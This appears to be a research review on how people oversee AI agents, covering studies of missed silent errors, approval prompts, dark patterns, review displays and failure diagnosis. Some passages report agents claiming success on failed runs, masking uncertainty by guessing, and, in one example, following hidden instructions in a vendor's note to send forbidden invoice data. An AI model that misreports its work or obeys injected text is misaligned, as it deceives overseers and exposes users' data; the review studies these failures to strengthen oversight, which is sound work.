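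The same problem affects the timings. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants caught the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so the figures don't show that an extra five minutes of checking would have caught the missed errors.

The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart and breathing activity with a watch. Neither set of measurements reliably distinguished the people who found an error from those who didn't, so the study gives little support for using such signals to detect inattention.

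### What changed in the second round

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They did extra checking in about nine cases out of ten in both rounds, but in the second they more often produced evidence that revealed the error and recognized the error from it. They produced such evidence in 15 cases in the first round and recognized the error in 11 of them, compared with 20 cases and 19 recognized errors in the second.

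Seeing their results between rounds may explain this. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, began to suspect a trap and checked more carefully. Practice could also explain it, and the study can't separate the two because no group continued without seeing any results. If feedback was the cause, the second-round figure is probably too optimistic for everyday use, where a person who books the wrong passengers may not find out until much later, and someone given a slightly wrong estimate of an aquarium saving may never find out.

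A visible failure is a more common kind of feedback. In interviews before the experiment, one person said that finding an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". The experiment gives some reason to think this effect is brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between.

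The figure of 1 in 11 comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Fading vigilance alone also doesn't quite explain it. Participants who met the silent error before the visible one in a round fixed 39% of the silent errors. If their alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level instead of dropping to 9%. Perhaps seeing a correct result makes people more trusting than they were at the start, but six people could also have done badly by chance.

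The counts are also off by one. The paper's overall fix rate for silent errors that came after a visible failure is 40% of 35 cases, or 14 fixes, but the two groups add up to 13. The missing case could matter because one group has only one success.

### Automation complacency

Researchers worried about this kind of lapse long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that industrial plant operators, whose job had changed from running a process to watching a machine run it, will not monitor the machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display where little happened for only about half an hour.

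One traditional remedy was to make the operator keep a log. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Users can likewise click "approve" on a long series of permission requests without noticing what they are approving.

In experiments published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation less closely when it was reliable, a tendency known as automation complacency. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed in 1995 that people were less able to step in when automation failed if it had removed them from active control. A later review by Strauch, which reuses Bainbridge's title *Ironies of Automation*, describes the problems as "still unresolved".

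Complacency could explain why a correct result would make people less careful, but it explains most of the errors that the programmers missed less well, because they ran checks in 65 of 71 cases. Many of those checks were the wrong ones. Bainbridge also argues that a person monitoring a complex process has to know what correct behavior looks like, which takes special training or a special display. This argument fits the missed errors better. The billing check, for example, required someone to think of a refund and know what the total should then be.

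Bainbridge also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A control system can compensate for a fault so well that the operator sees nothing unusual until the fault is beyond control. The agent that guessed the youth price also masked a problem. If it had stopped and reported that it couldn't find the price, every user would have known. Six of the 12 Magentic-UI participants wanted the agent to ask more questions, though stopping at every small uncertainty would be tiresome. Two of them suggested that it ask several at once.

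### Deceptive web pages

Some web pages are built to mislead users with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Agents also encounter these designs, so it matters whether a person watching the agent will notice them.

People working alone often fall for deceptive designs too. *DECEPTICON* (2025) gave 200 people web tasks containing dark patterns without warning them. The designs succeeded in 31% of attempts on generated pages and 33% on examples from real websites, compared with over 70% against the agents tested. People did even worse with fine print. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 97.4% of participants consented to privacy policies with harmful terms.

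In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people overseeing an agent on pages with dark patterns. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an early commercial web agent, doing eight others. Every task had one dark pattern, and the researchers didn't tell participants what the study was about. They counted letting a recording continue as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

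Oversight made the most difference on the patterns that people working alone often fell for. Even so, these five remained the hardest:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded choices | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
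| Registration that only seems required | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On the other 11 patterns, participants overseeing the agent avoided the trap at least 90% of the time. The paper's text describes an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows better results in ten, equal in four and worse in two. Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so one person's choice moves it by about nine points.

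These results are partly due to Operator's own behavior. When Tang and colleagues tested it without human participants, it avoided the other 11 patterns on its own and stopped to ask the user only on the five in the table. If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, people did worst on the patterns where it returned the decision to them. They almost always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, but this didn't ensure that they noticed what was wrong with the page.

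Participants also avoided some traps without noticing them. They often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Participants lost nothing by skipping a recording, but someone who needed the product might have carried on.

Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks where they oversaw the agent and 59% of those they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the item the agent chose. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent was making its choices, and eight described switching between reading its written plan and watching the browser, often missing actions as they did so. Overseeing the agent led to safer outcomes overall, even though people saw less of the page.

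### Requests that exceed the user's instructions

People also miss problems when an agent stops to ask for approval. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, people using an ordinary approval prompt allowed 55% of the requests that broke the user's stated limits (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). Half of the requests in the study were violations. Violations are presumably much rarer in real use, so people may be less alert to them.

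People sometimes approve an unrequested action because they like it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They approved 96 of the 238 excessive actions, or 40%.

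The rate varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Twelve let it read private messages, and only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. The total of 96 therefore mixes oversights with extras that people were happy to accept, and the study provides no way to separate them.

Some approvals lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't explain what the action would do to their files, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The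 collection includes only cases that somebody reported, so it can't show how often approval fails.

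## What kind of display helps people find errors?

A complete trace of the flight booking includes the click that added a child, but few people will read through every click to find it. A summary takes seconds to read but may record only that the agent searched for flights. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on an agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

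Designers have tried to address this with displays that show people what to check in a finished run, and with others that signal when to look at a run in progress.

### Three shorter displays

After watching people struggle with Magentic-UI's full trace, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays:

- a flowchart, with boxes for the main actions and arrows for their order
- a cited summary, which is a short paragraph with underlined phrases that open the matching screenshots
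- a list of requirements that the answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made where the user hadn't specified something

For the flight booking, the requirements would include two adults and a one-way ticket. An assumption might be that nobody needs to check a bag.

The researchers tried the displays on 12 employees of a large technology firm, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study. Participants imagined they had given the agent a task and come back to find it finished. They saw the answer and one of the displays, and could also open the full trace. They then judged whether the answer was correct or said they had too little information to tell. The tasks came from AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, and the agent ran on GPT-4o. Each display had its own three tasks, and the agent had got two of them wrong.

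| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers are consistent with 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so the best and worst displays differ by six verdicts. Differences between the tasks could easily explain that gap. One of the flowchart's wrong answers linked to the wrong set of dog genome files, while both wrong answers for the requirements display were about gyms, which most people would find easier to judge. The marking also varied between displays. "Insufficient information" counted as a correct verdict for both of the cited summary's wrong answers, but for only one of the two wrong answers in each of the other displays.

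Participants using the requirements display went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary. Some felt lost without the order of events. The requirements display's better result may therefore come partly from the extra time they spent reading the trace it was meant to replace.

On average, participants liked the requirements display best and Magentic-UI's full trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first.

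### Why a reasonable process misled people

Six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another believed the result because the steps seemed logical.

But a flowchart of the flight booking would leave out the same detail as the plan, because a box labeled "set the passengers" looks the same whether the agent pressed the right plus sign or the wrong one.

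Looking at the process did help when the agent had left out a step. One participant caught an error in a search for family hikes by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the people recommending the hikes had children. An outline of the process can therefore help people spot a bad plan, but it's a poor way to find mistakes the agent made while carrying out its plan.

Supporting evidence misled people too. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the sort of information they would have relied on themselves. Others didn't open every screenshot when several supported the same point.

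The list of assumptions was popular, and two participants used it to find errors. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people watching Operator were frustrated that it chose among several valid options without consulting them. A list of assumptions lets people review such choices afterwards.

### A checklist linked to the trace

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant text and highlighted screenshot.

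Twelve new participants, again from a large technology firm, compared this display with a copy of Magentic-UI's ordinary one. With each display, every participant judged two right answers and two wrong ones, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers balanced the tasks across displays this time and used GPT-5 for the runs. They asked participants to take about five minutes per answer and let them search the web freely.

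| Measure | Ordinary trace | Linked checklist | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 270.8 s | 229.6 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

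Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a small correction for sample size. In the third row, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the spread is about 1.34 points, which gives 0.88 before the correction and 0.85 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The confidence intervals are very wide. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the one for time is consistent with no effect. The interval for people's confidence when they were wrong only just excludes zero, and because the researchers made many comparisons, that result could be due to chance.

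The accuracy result looks worse for the checklist when the averages are converted to counts. Participants gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the checklist. They rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the checklist did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct verdicts came from right answers, since participants mistakenly rejected two of these with the ordinary trace and none with the checklist.

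The checklist did change how confident participants were when they missed errors. With the ordinary trace, they were on average 1.41 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one. With the checklist, they were on average about equally confident in both cases, so low confidence was no longer a sign that an answer might be wrong.

The green check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a check mark. Such a checklist for the flight booking could have a green mark next to "two adults". Participants could still click through to the screenshot, but the mark gave them a reason not to.

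Many people also checked the parts that were easy to check. Nine looked at calculations, for example, and some then missed an error elsewhere. One of the wrong answers put the saving from annual passes to an art museum at $195 instead of $265, and repeating the multiplication wouldn't reveal that error if it came from a wrong ticket price.

All 12 participants thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. Thoroughness is hard to check from any trace, because it requires knowing about sources the agent never opened. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

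A real product would have to generate the checklist automatically, which could introduce further mistakes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of automated monitors that could do part of this work. It measures whether they can find important choices an agent made without telling the user, and whether they can point to the evidence.

Displays can more easily help people find a fact in a trace than an error. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a display that separates an agent's reasoning, actions and files into different views. Eight participants answered questions about finished runs 38% faster than with an existing dashboard, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. But the researchers gave them the questions and guidance on where to look, whereas someone reviewing the flight booking must first think to ask about the passengers.

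### A summary that doesn't rely on the agent

Hossain and colleagues tried a different source of facts in their experiment on approval prompts. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but it is forbidden because of the rows the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

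Their display quotes the user's original restriction and adds one sentence: the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows, and approving the request will send it. The display doesn't label the action a violation. The added sentence comes from a recorder that tracks which files the agent used to make other files and doesn't use the agent's description of its work.

The experiment had four groups of 20 people, each with a different screen:

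| Approval screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Adds the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

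Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence reduced bad approvals by another 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People with this display also decided slightly faster than those with the log. The display made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests.

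Confidence matched accuracy a little better with the consequence display than with the log, whereas the Microsoft checklist made people more confident in their mistakes. This is plausibly because Hossain and colleagues showed participants only correct consequence statements, while the Microsoft checklist repeated the agent's errors. In a separate test without participants, the recorder's software identified 89.2% of violations. When it misses a violation, users could see a reassuring summary that omits the crucial sentence. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing deliberately wrong summaries next, which would show whether their display also creates false confidence.

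### Sidekick

The Microsoft participants gave the finished run their full attention, but people who delegate a task usually want to do something else while the agent works. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a display for that situation.

Sidekick adds a small window that stays on top of whatever the user is doing. It shows a one-sentence summary of the agent's activity, a thumbnail of its screen and a color. After every action, a separate model compares screenshots from before and after and judges whether the action achieved what it was supposed to. The software counts how many actions in a row have failed:

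| Failed actions in a row | Signal |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Green |
| 4 to 6 | Yellow |
| 7 or 8 | Orange |
| 9 or more | Red, and the agent pauses |

When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick replays the agent's actions with a spoken explanation, and the agent waits until the replay ends. If the user stays to watch, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud and marks each click on the screen.

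The color rule suits an agent that is stuck, such as one that keeps clicking an unresponsive button. It would not catch the passenger error. Pressing the wrong plus sign counts as at most one failed action, and the count resets when the next action works, so the window would stay green all the way to payment.

Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick with 30 people recruited at their institution. Participants solved two-digit arithmetic problems while an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had three columns of 16 entries, and the researchers told the agent to put two random errors in each column.

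Each arithmetic answer gained or lost one point. A correct spreadsheet entry earned 3 points, a blank earned nothing and a wrong entry lost 12, so correcting an error added 15 points. If the agent filled the whole sheet and the user fixed none of the six errors, the spreadsheet score would be 42 × 3 − 6 × 12 = 54. Fixing all six would raise it to 144.

Participants worked in eight-minute sessions. They did both tasks by hand in the first and last sessions and had the agent's help in the six between. They used an ordinary chat window in two of those six, the chat window along with a small window that had text summaries but no changing colors in two others, and Sidekick in the remaining two.

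| Measure | By hand | Chat | Chat and peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

Sidekick users left about half as many errors as chat users, or 1.2 fewer on average, a statistically significant difference. Each correction earned 15 points, so this accounts for about 18 of the 19.5 points between the two spreadsheet scores. Arithmetic scores didn't differ significantly, so participants apparently didn't neglect their main task to correct more errors.

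People's total scores were clearly higher with Sidekick than with peripheral text (p = .001), but Sidekick's advantage over plain chat was not statistically significant (p = .079). If Sidekick and chat were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time. The paper's abstract reports a significant improvement in multitasking over both, which overstates the comparison with chat. The size of the gain also depends on the scoring. Chang and colleagues chose the 12-point penalty because people in pilot studies overlooked errors when it was smaller. With a 3-point penalty, 1.2 fewer errors would add only about 7 points.

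Participants rated the work as less demanding with any version of the agent than by hand, but their ratings didn't differ significantly between the three displays. Sidekick's demand rating was a point higher than plain chat's. Participants also switched to the agent's window about as often with each display. One explained that checking the agent "becomes an extra task". Another preferred plain chat because Sidekick had "too many things going on".

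The test can't show which part of Sidekick helped. Twenty-one participants praised the colors, but two wrong numbers in a column would seldom cause four failed actions in a row, so the colors probably revealed few of the planted errors directly. The replay may have helped more with those errors, because it showed people which cells the agent had just filled in. Testing a version with the colors but no replay would have helped to separate their effects.

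Keeping a summary in view wasn't enough. The text window did no better than chat, and some participants found it impossible to read while doing arithmetic. Its color never changed, which one person said "made it seem everything was fine".

### What to check and when to look

The Microsoft checklist is for users who have already decided to review the run. Sidekick helps users decide whether to review it but gives less guidance on what to examine. ReUseIt's failure messages help a little with both, since they appear when a particular check fails.

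An agent's own report is a poor guide to when people should check its work. *CURA* (2026), which proposes an external alarm for computer-use agents, found that agents ended 90% of failed test runs by claiming success and none by declaring failure.

Besides raising an alarm, the software can schedule checks in advance. Suppose a run of 30 steps goes wrong at step 5. If the user checks only at the end, they have to find the error, and the agent then has to repeat 26 steps. If the agent stops for a check every ten steps, the user can catch the error at step 10, and the agent repeats only six. These checks add two interruptions, which don't help if nothing has gone wrong.

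In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that schedules checkpoints to minimize the expected total time. In interviews before the main experiment, seven of eight people disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was also unappealing, and one person said they would rather do the task themselves. In the experiment, 48 people monitored agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. The scheduled checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of 48 people preferred them.

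Scheduled checks could help with silent errors because they don't depend on software detecting a problem, but the person still has to notice the error when the agent stops. A checkpoint that also displayed the requirements might work better, but the Microsoft results give little reason to assume it would without a test.

Every interruption also uses some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that requires 500 reviews a day may be less safe than one that requires five, because routine requests tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. Designers can't easily limit requests to risky actions, because people don't fully agree on which actions are risky. When reviewers labeled 125 actions by a coding agent, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

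Some people would ignore a better signal anyway. Dissanayake and colleagues held interviews before their programming experiment, and one person told them that they knowingly accepted code without reading it, calling this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. An alert can help someone who has lost track of the agent, but this person had already decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

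### Other proposed aids

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reports no experiment of its own, collects many more ideas for keeping people attentive. Two are new, but most draw on earlier research, much of it about AI advice or older kinds of automation.

Several displays use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think when they might otherwise accept an answer automatically. For instance, an interface might ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, in which these measures reduced overreliance but explanations did not. The measures didn't eliminate overreliance, and the experiment involved individual AI suggestions, not long runs by an agent.

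People tend to dislike these measures. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may also learn to get past them by typing something meaningless.

The main proposals have received quite different amounts of testing:

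| Proposal | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Ask for the user's own answer first, or let them choose when to see the AI's | Tested with AI suggestions, not with agents |
| Ask for explicit verification before a consequential action | Tested by Hossain and colleagues; many bad approvals remained |
| Set limits on what the agent may do alone | Tested by Yan, using permission policies written by users |
| Let the agent finish a unit of work, then review it as a batch | Partly tested by Zhou and colleagues, as scheduled checks |
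| Use interfaces that direct attention | Tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Chang and colleagues |
| Run automated checks before human review | Tested without human reviewers |
| Plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Used to measure attention, not yet to improve it |
| Track whether reviewers seek more evidence as the stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Track whether the agent's writing style changes as reviewers tire | New proposal, untested |
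| Schedule breaks and rotate reviewers between tasks | Rotation studied in older automation, not with agents |
| Separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval | Proposed without a test |

Automated checks have some of the most encouraging results. When Hossain and colleagues let their recorder block actions by itself, an agent running on a small Llama model carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52. It still completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Zhao and colleagues had a model audit another agent's work and send it back if anything was missing. One small model's completion rate rose from 44% to 78% after one audit. The scoring program checked only whether the required files existed, so a file with the wrong contents would have passed.

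Planted errors are attractive because reviewers can learn that they have just missed a mistake, which they often can't in ordinary work. Dissanayake's programmers did better after seeing their results, although practice could also explain the improvement. An employer could also use planted errors to find out who needs a break. The position paper acknowledges that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could turn the data into a performance score.

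The paper also describes how displays could get worse over time. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired person who approves a confident, easily skimmed report rewards the agent for writing more like that. This is a hypothesis that none of the display studies measured.

Its authors expect better interfaces to help but doubt that they can overcome the fatigue of long sessions. The experiments on displays provide little evidence about fatigue because they were short. Sidekick's sessions lasted eight minutes each, and the third Microsoft study took an hour in total. Errors were also common in both studies. Half the Microsoft answers were wrong, and every full Sidekick spreadsheet contained six planted mistakes, so neither study shows how well these displays would work with an agent that rarely fails.

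## How do people diagnose a failure and write guidance?

Someone who knows that a run failed still has to find the step that went wrong and decide what to tell the agent. Before building ReUseIt, Liu and colleagues watched six employees of a large company do both. Each participant examined three failed web tasks, from a set that covered flights, housing, pet adoption, product prices, research papers and news. Using a screen recording and the workflow the agent had followed, they explained aloud what had gone wrong and then edited the workflow to prevent it.

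All six participants used language models daily, and three rated themselves experts at writing complex prompts. They knew from the start that every run had failed, so the study doesn't test whether people can notice an error.

### What the participants found

All the participants found problems by pausing and replaying the recording. Some also used the workflow, which could suggest a cause. One participant guessed that the agent relied on keyword searches because nothing in its workflow explained what else it could do on the site.

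The problems fell into five kinds. The examples here apply them to tasks like those in the study:

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Filters not applied | The agent searches for homes but leaves out one of the requested filters |
| Blocked navigation | Clicking a text field opens a menu, and the agent can't get past it |
| Random clicks or scrolling | The agent loses track of its place on the page and clicks something unrelated |
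| Ambiguous intent | The user asks for the "top" result, and the agent doesn't know what "top" means |
| Partial actions | The agent fills in the flight form but never presses the search button |

Participants spotted a missing filter fairly easily. They had more trouble identifying the problem when the goal was subjective, when the agent did something unexpected, or when the website itself might have caused the failure. One participant saw the agent click a search box with no effect and said, "it could be a website glitch, but hard to say." Another couldn't find the article the agent had selected on the page.

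What the person should write depends on the cause of the failure. If the agent clicked just outside the search box, a better description of the box might help, but it won't help if the page was slow to respond and the agent needs to wait or reload.

Four of the six participants often asked for confirmation that they had understood a failure correctly. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the diagnoses with known causes, so we can't tell from the study how often they were right. Diagnosis took about half of the participants' task time.

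### Five ways to write guidance

Participants used five strategies and often combined them. Three people made the wording more specific. The other four strategies, each used by two people, were splitting instructions into smaller steps, adding checks, listing the actions available to the agent, and adding tips for recovering from common problems.

The flight booking can show all five. Suppose the original workflow has three steps:

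1. Open the travel site.
2. Search for a one-way flight on the requested date for the requested passengers.
3. Book the cheapest flight.

An edited version might look like this:

| Edited step | Strategy |
|---|---|
| 1. Open the travel site. If a banner covers the search form, close it first. | Recovery tip |
| 2. Open the trip menu. The options are "one-way", "round-trip" and "multi-city". Choose "one-way". | List of possible actions |
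| 3. Enter the departure city.<br>4. Enter the destination.<br>5. Select the requested date. | Smaller steps |
| 6. Open the passenger panel. Set the number of adults with the plus and minus signs in the "adults" row. | More specific wording |
| 7. Check that the panel shows the requested numbers of adults and children. If it doesn't, correct each row and check again. | Check |
| 8. Press "search", sort the results by price and book the cheapest flight. | Smaller steps |

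Steps 6 and 7 deal with the passenger error. Step 2 deals with another mistake Liu and colleagues saw, in which an agent chose a round trip on Google Flights for a user who wanted a one-way ticket.

The edited workflow doesn't mention two adults or next Friday, so it would also work for someone traveling alone in March. When ReUseIt writes workflows automatically, its prompts likewise tell the model to leave specific names, numbers and dates out of the checks and recovery actions.

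Two participants weren't sure how much detail the agent could use. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants edited messages to a team of agents 24 times over eight sessions. Most often they added more specific instructions. Less often, and in equal numbers, they shortened instructions or changed the goal of the plan. One person, for example, steered the agents toward writing code after they had failed to find an answer on the web. Shortening can help because language models have difficulty following every part of a long instruction.

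### Which strategies worked best

Liu and colleagues then reran the tasks with each participant's edited workflow. The edits raised the success rate by only about five percentage points on average, but the results varied a lot between people:

| Participant | Strategies | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Wording, checks, recovery tips | Flights, prices, news | 75.0% |
| P5 | Wording | Flights, prices, news | 70.0% |
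| P3 | Checks | Flights, prices, news | 58.3% |
| P6 | Smaller steps, lists of actions | Housing, pets, papers | 88.9% |
| P4 | Lists of actions, recovery tips | Housing, pets, papers | 80.0% |
| P2 | Wording, smaller steps | Housing, pets, papers | 68.9% |

P6 and P4 had the highest rates, so Liu and colleagues associate the best results with smaller steps, lists of actions and recovery tips. But P6 and P4 also seem to have had easier tasks. The agent succeeded in 80% of the housing and pet runs with the unedited workflow, compared with 42.5% of the flight runs.

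Comparing people who had the same tasks is fairer, but it doesn't settle the ranking either. P6 and P2 had the best and worst results in their group although both used smaller steps, and P1 and P3 had the best and worst in theirs although both used checks. Lists of actions look promising, since the two people who used them did better than the third person with the same tasks. But participants chose and combined their own strategies, so P6 may simply have been better at diagnosing failures or writing instructions.

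Differences on a single task can also be tiny. P2's edited workflows succeeded in 73.3% of the housing runs, compared with 80% without edits. Those percentages fit 11 and 12 successes out of 15, so one run could account for the decline.

### Messages that explain a failure

ReUseIt tries to do some of the diagnosis for the user. When a workflow step has an execution guard, the software takes a screenshot and asks a language model whether the guard's condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent retries the step up to three times, using the recovery action. If that fails too, the software sends the user a message with four parts. For the flight booking, the message might contain:

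| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the run failed | The step that sets the passengers |
| Why it failed | The panel shows one adult and one child, but the user asked for two adults |
| What the agent did | It pressed the plus sign in the children row |
| What the user might tell it | Remove the child, then use the plus sign in the adults row |

The user can reply in ordinary language. A model turns the reply into a new check or recovery action and adds it to the workflow.

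This message would make the passenger error easy to diagnose, but it appears only if the workflow already has a suitable check. ReUseIt writes its checks by searching the agent's messages from failed runs for phrases such as "failed to" or "couldn't". An agent that adds a child by mistake may report that it set the passengers successfully, leaving no such phrase to find. Errors that the agent doesn't report are therefore the most likely to lack a check.

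Liu and colleagues showed the messages to nine people, four of whom had taken part in the first study. Each person examined six runs. The agent had no workflow in two of them, an ordinary Magentic-UI plan in two, and a ReUseIt workflow in the other two. The table gives the number of positive, neutral and negative ratings, in that order:

| Question | No workflow | Magentic-UI plan | ReUseIt |
|---|---|---|---|
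| Did the messages help you understand the agent's actions and problems? | 3 / 4 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 3 | 7 / 2 / 0 |
| Did they help you give guidance? | 1 / 3 / 5 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 5 / 4 / 0 |
| Did the agent need little guidance? | 0 / 3 / 6 | 3 / 2 / 4 | 6 / 2 / 1 |

People clearly preferred ReUseIt, but the ratings don't show how much of that preference was due to the messages rather than the rest of the system. Participants wrote nine pieces of guidance for ReUseIt and 17 for each of the alternatives. However, the agent succeeded more often with a ReUseIt workflow, so it would have needed less guidance even with worse messages. Guidance averaged 43 words with both ReUseIt and the Magentic-UI plan, so the messages don't seem to have made each correction shorter.

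In interviews, one participant said that without ReUseIt they had "no idea what went wrong or if it actually went wrong", whereas with it they mostly confirmed what they had seen and updated the steps. Another found that the workflow already contained some of the advice in the message. The message didn't explain why that advice hadn't been enough, so the participant had to work it out.

A third participant liked the checks because "you don't have to watch the agent very carefully". Watching less closely is reasonable if the checks cover the likely mistakes, but it could make people less likely to catch other mistakes. The study measured how helpful people found the messages but didn't test whether the messages helped people diagnose failures more accurately.

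### Finding the first mistake

Testing a diagnosis requires a record of what really went wrong. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 204 failed runs on OSWorld, the test of desktop tasks. The runs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (144), Gemini 2.5 Pro (30) and Qwen 3.5 (30).

For each run, two researchers separately looked for the root cause, which they defined as the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. They worked backward from the final failure, skipping any step that only carried forward an earlier problem. They also recorded their evidence and what the agent should have done.

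In one run, an agent asked to make a line chart in a spreadsheet produced a chart with points but no lines. The root cause was at step 21, where the agent treated "Points and Lines" as selected although the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. An earlier draft of *CUADebug* describes an agent that was supposed to turn some slide numbers red. It clicked the frame around a number instead of the text, kept formatting and reported success, but the number stayed gray.

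Zhang and colleagues sorted the root causes into five categories:

| Category | Question | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | Did the agent choose the wrong plan, or fail to follow or revise it? | 110 |
| Perception | Did it misunderstand what was on the screen? | 36 |
| Grounding and interaction | Did it know what to do but act on the wrong target or in the wrong way? | 25 |
| Others | Was the task impossible, and did the agent try it anyway? | 20 |
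| External or system | Did the computer, a tool or the test itself get in the way? | 13 |

The categories contain 30 subtypes, 22 of which occurred in these runs. The most common were breaking the task into the wrong steps (23 runs), wasting steps (21) and acting on the wrong part of the screen (21). The passenger error would be an example of the last. In ten runs, the benchmark was at fault.

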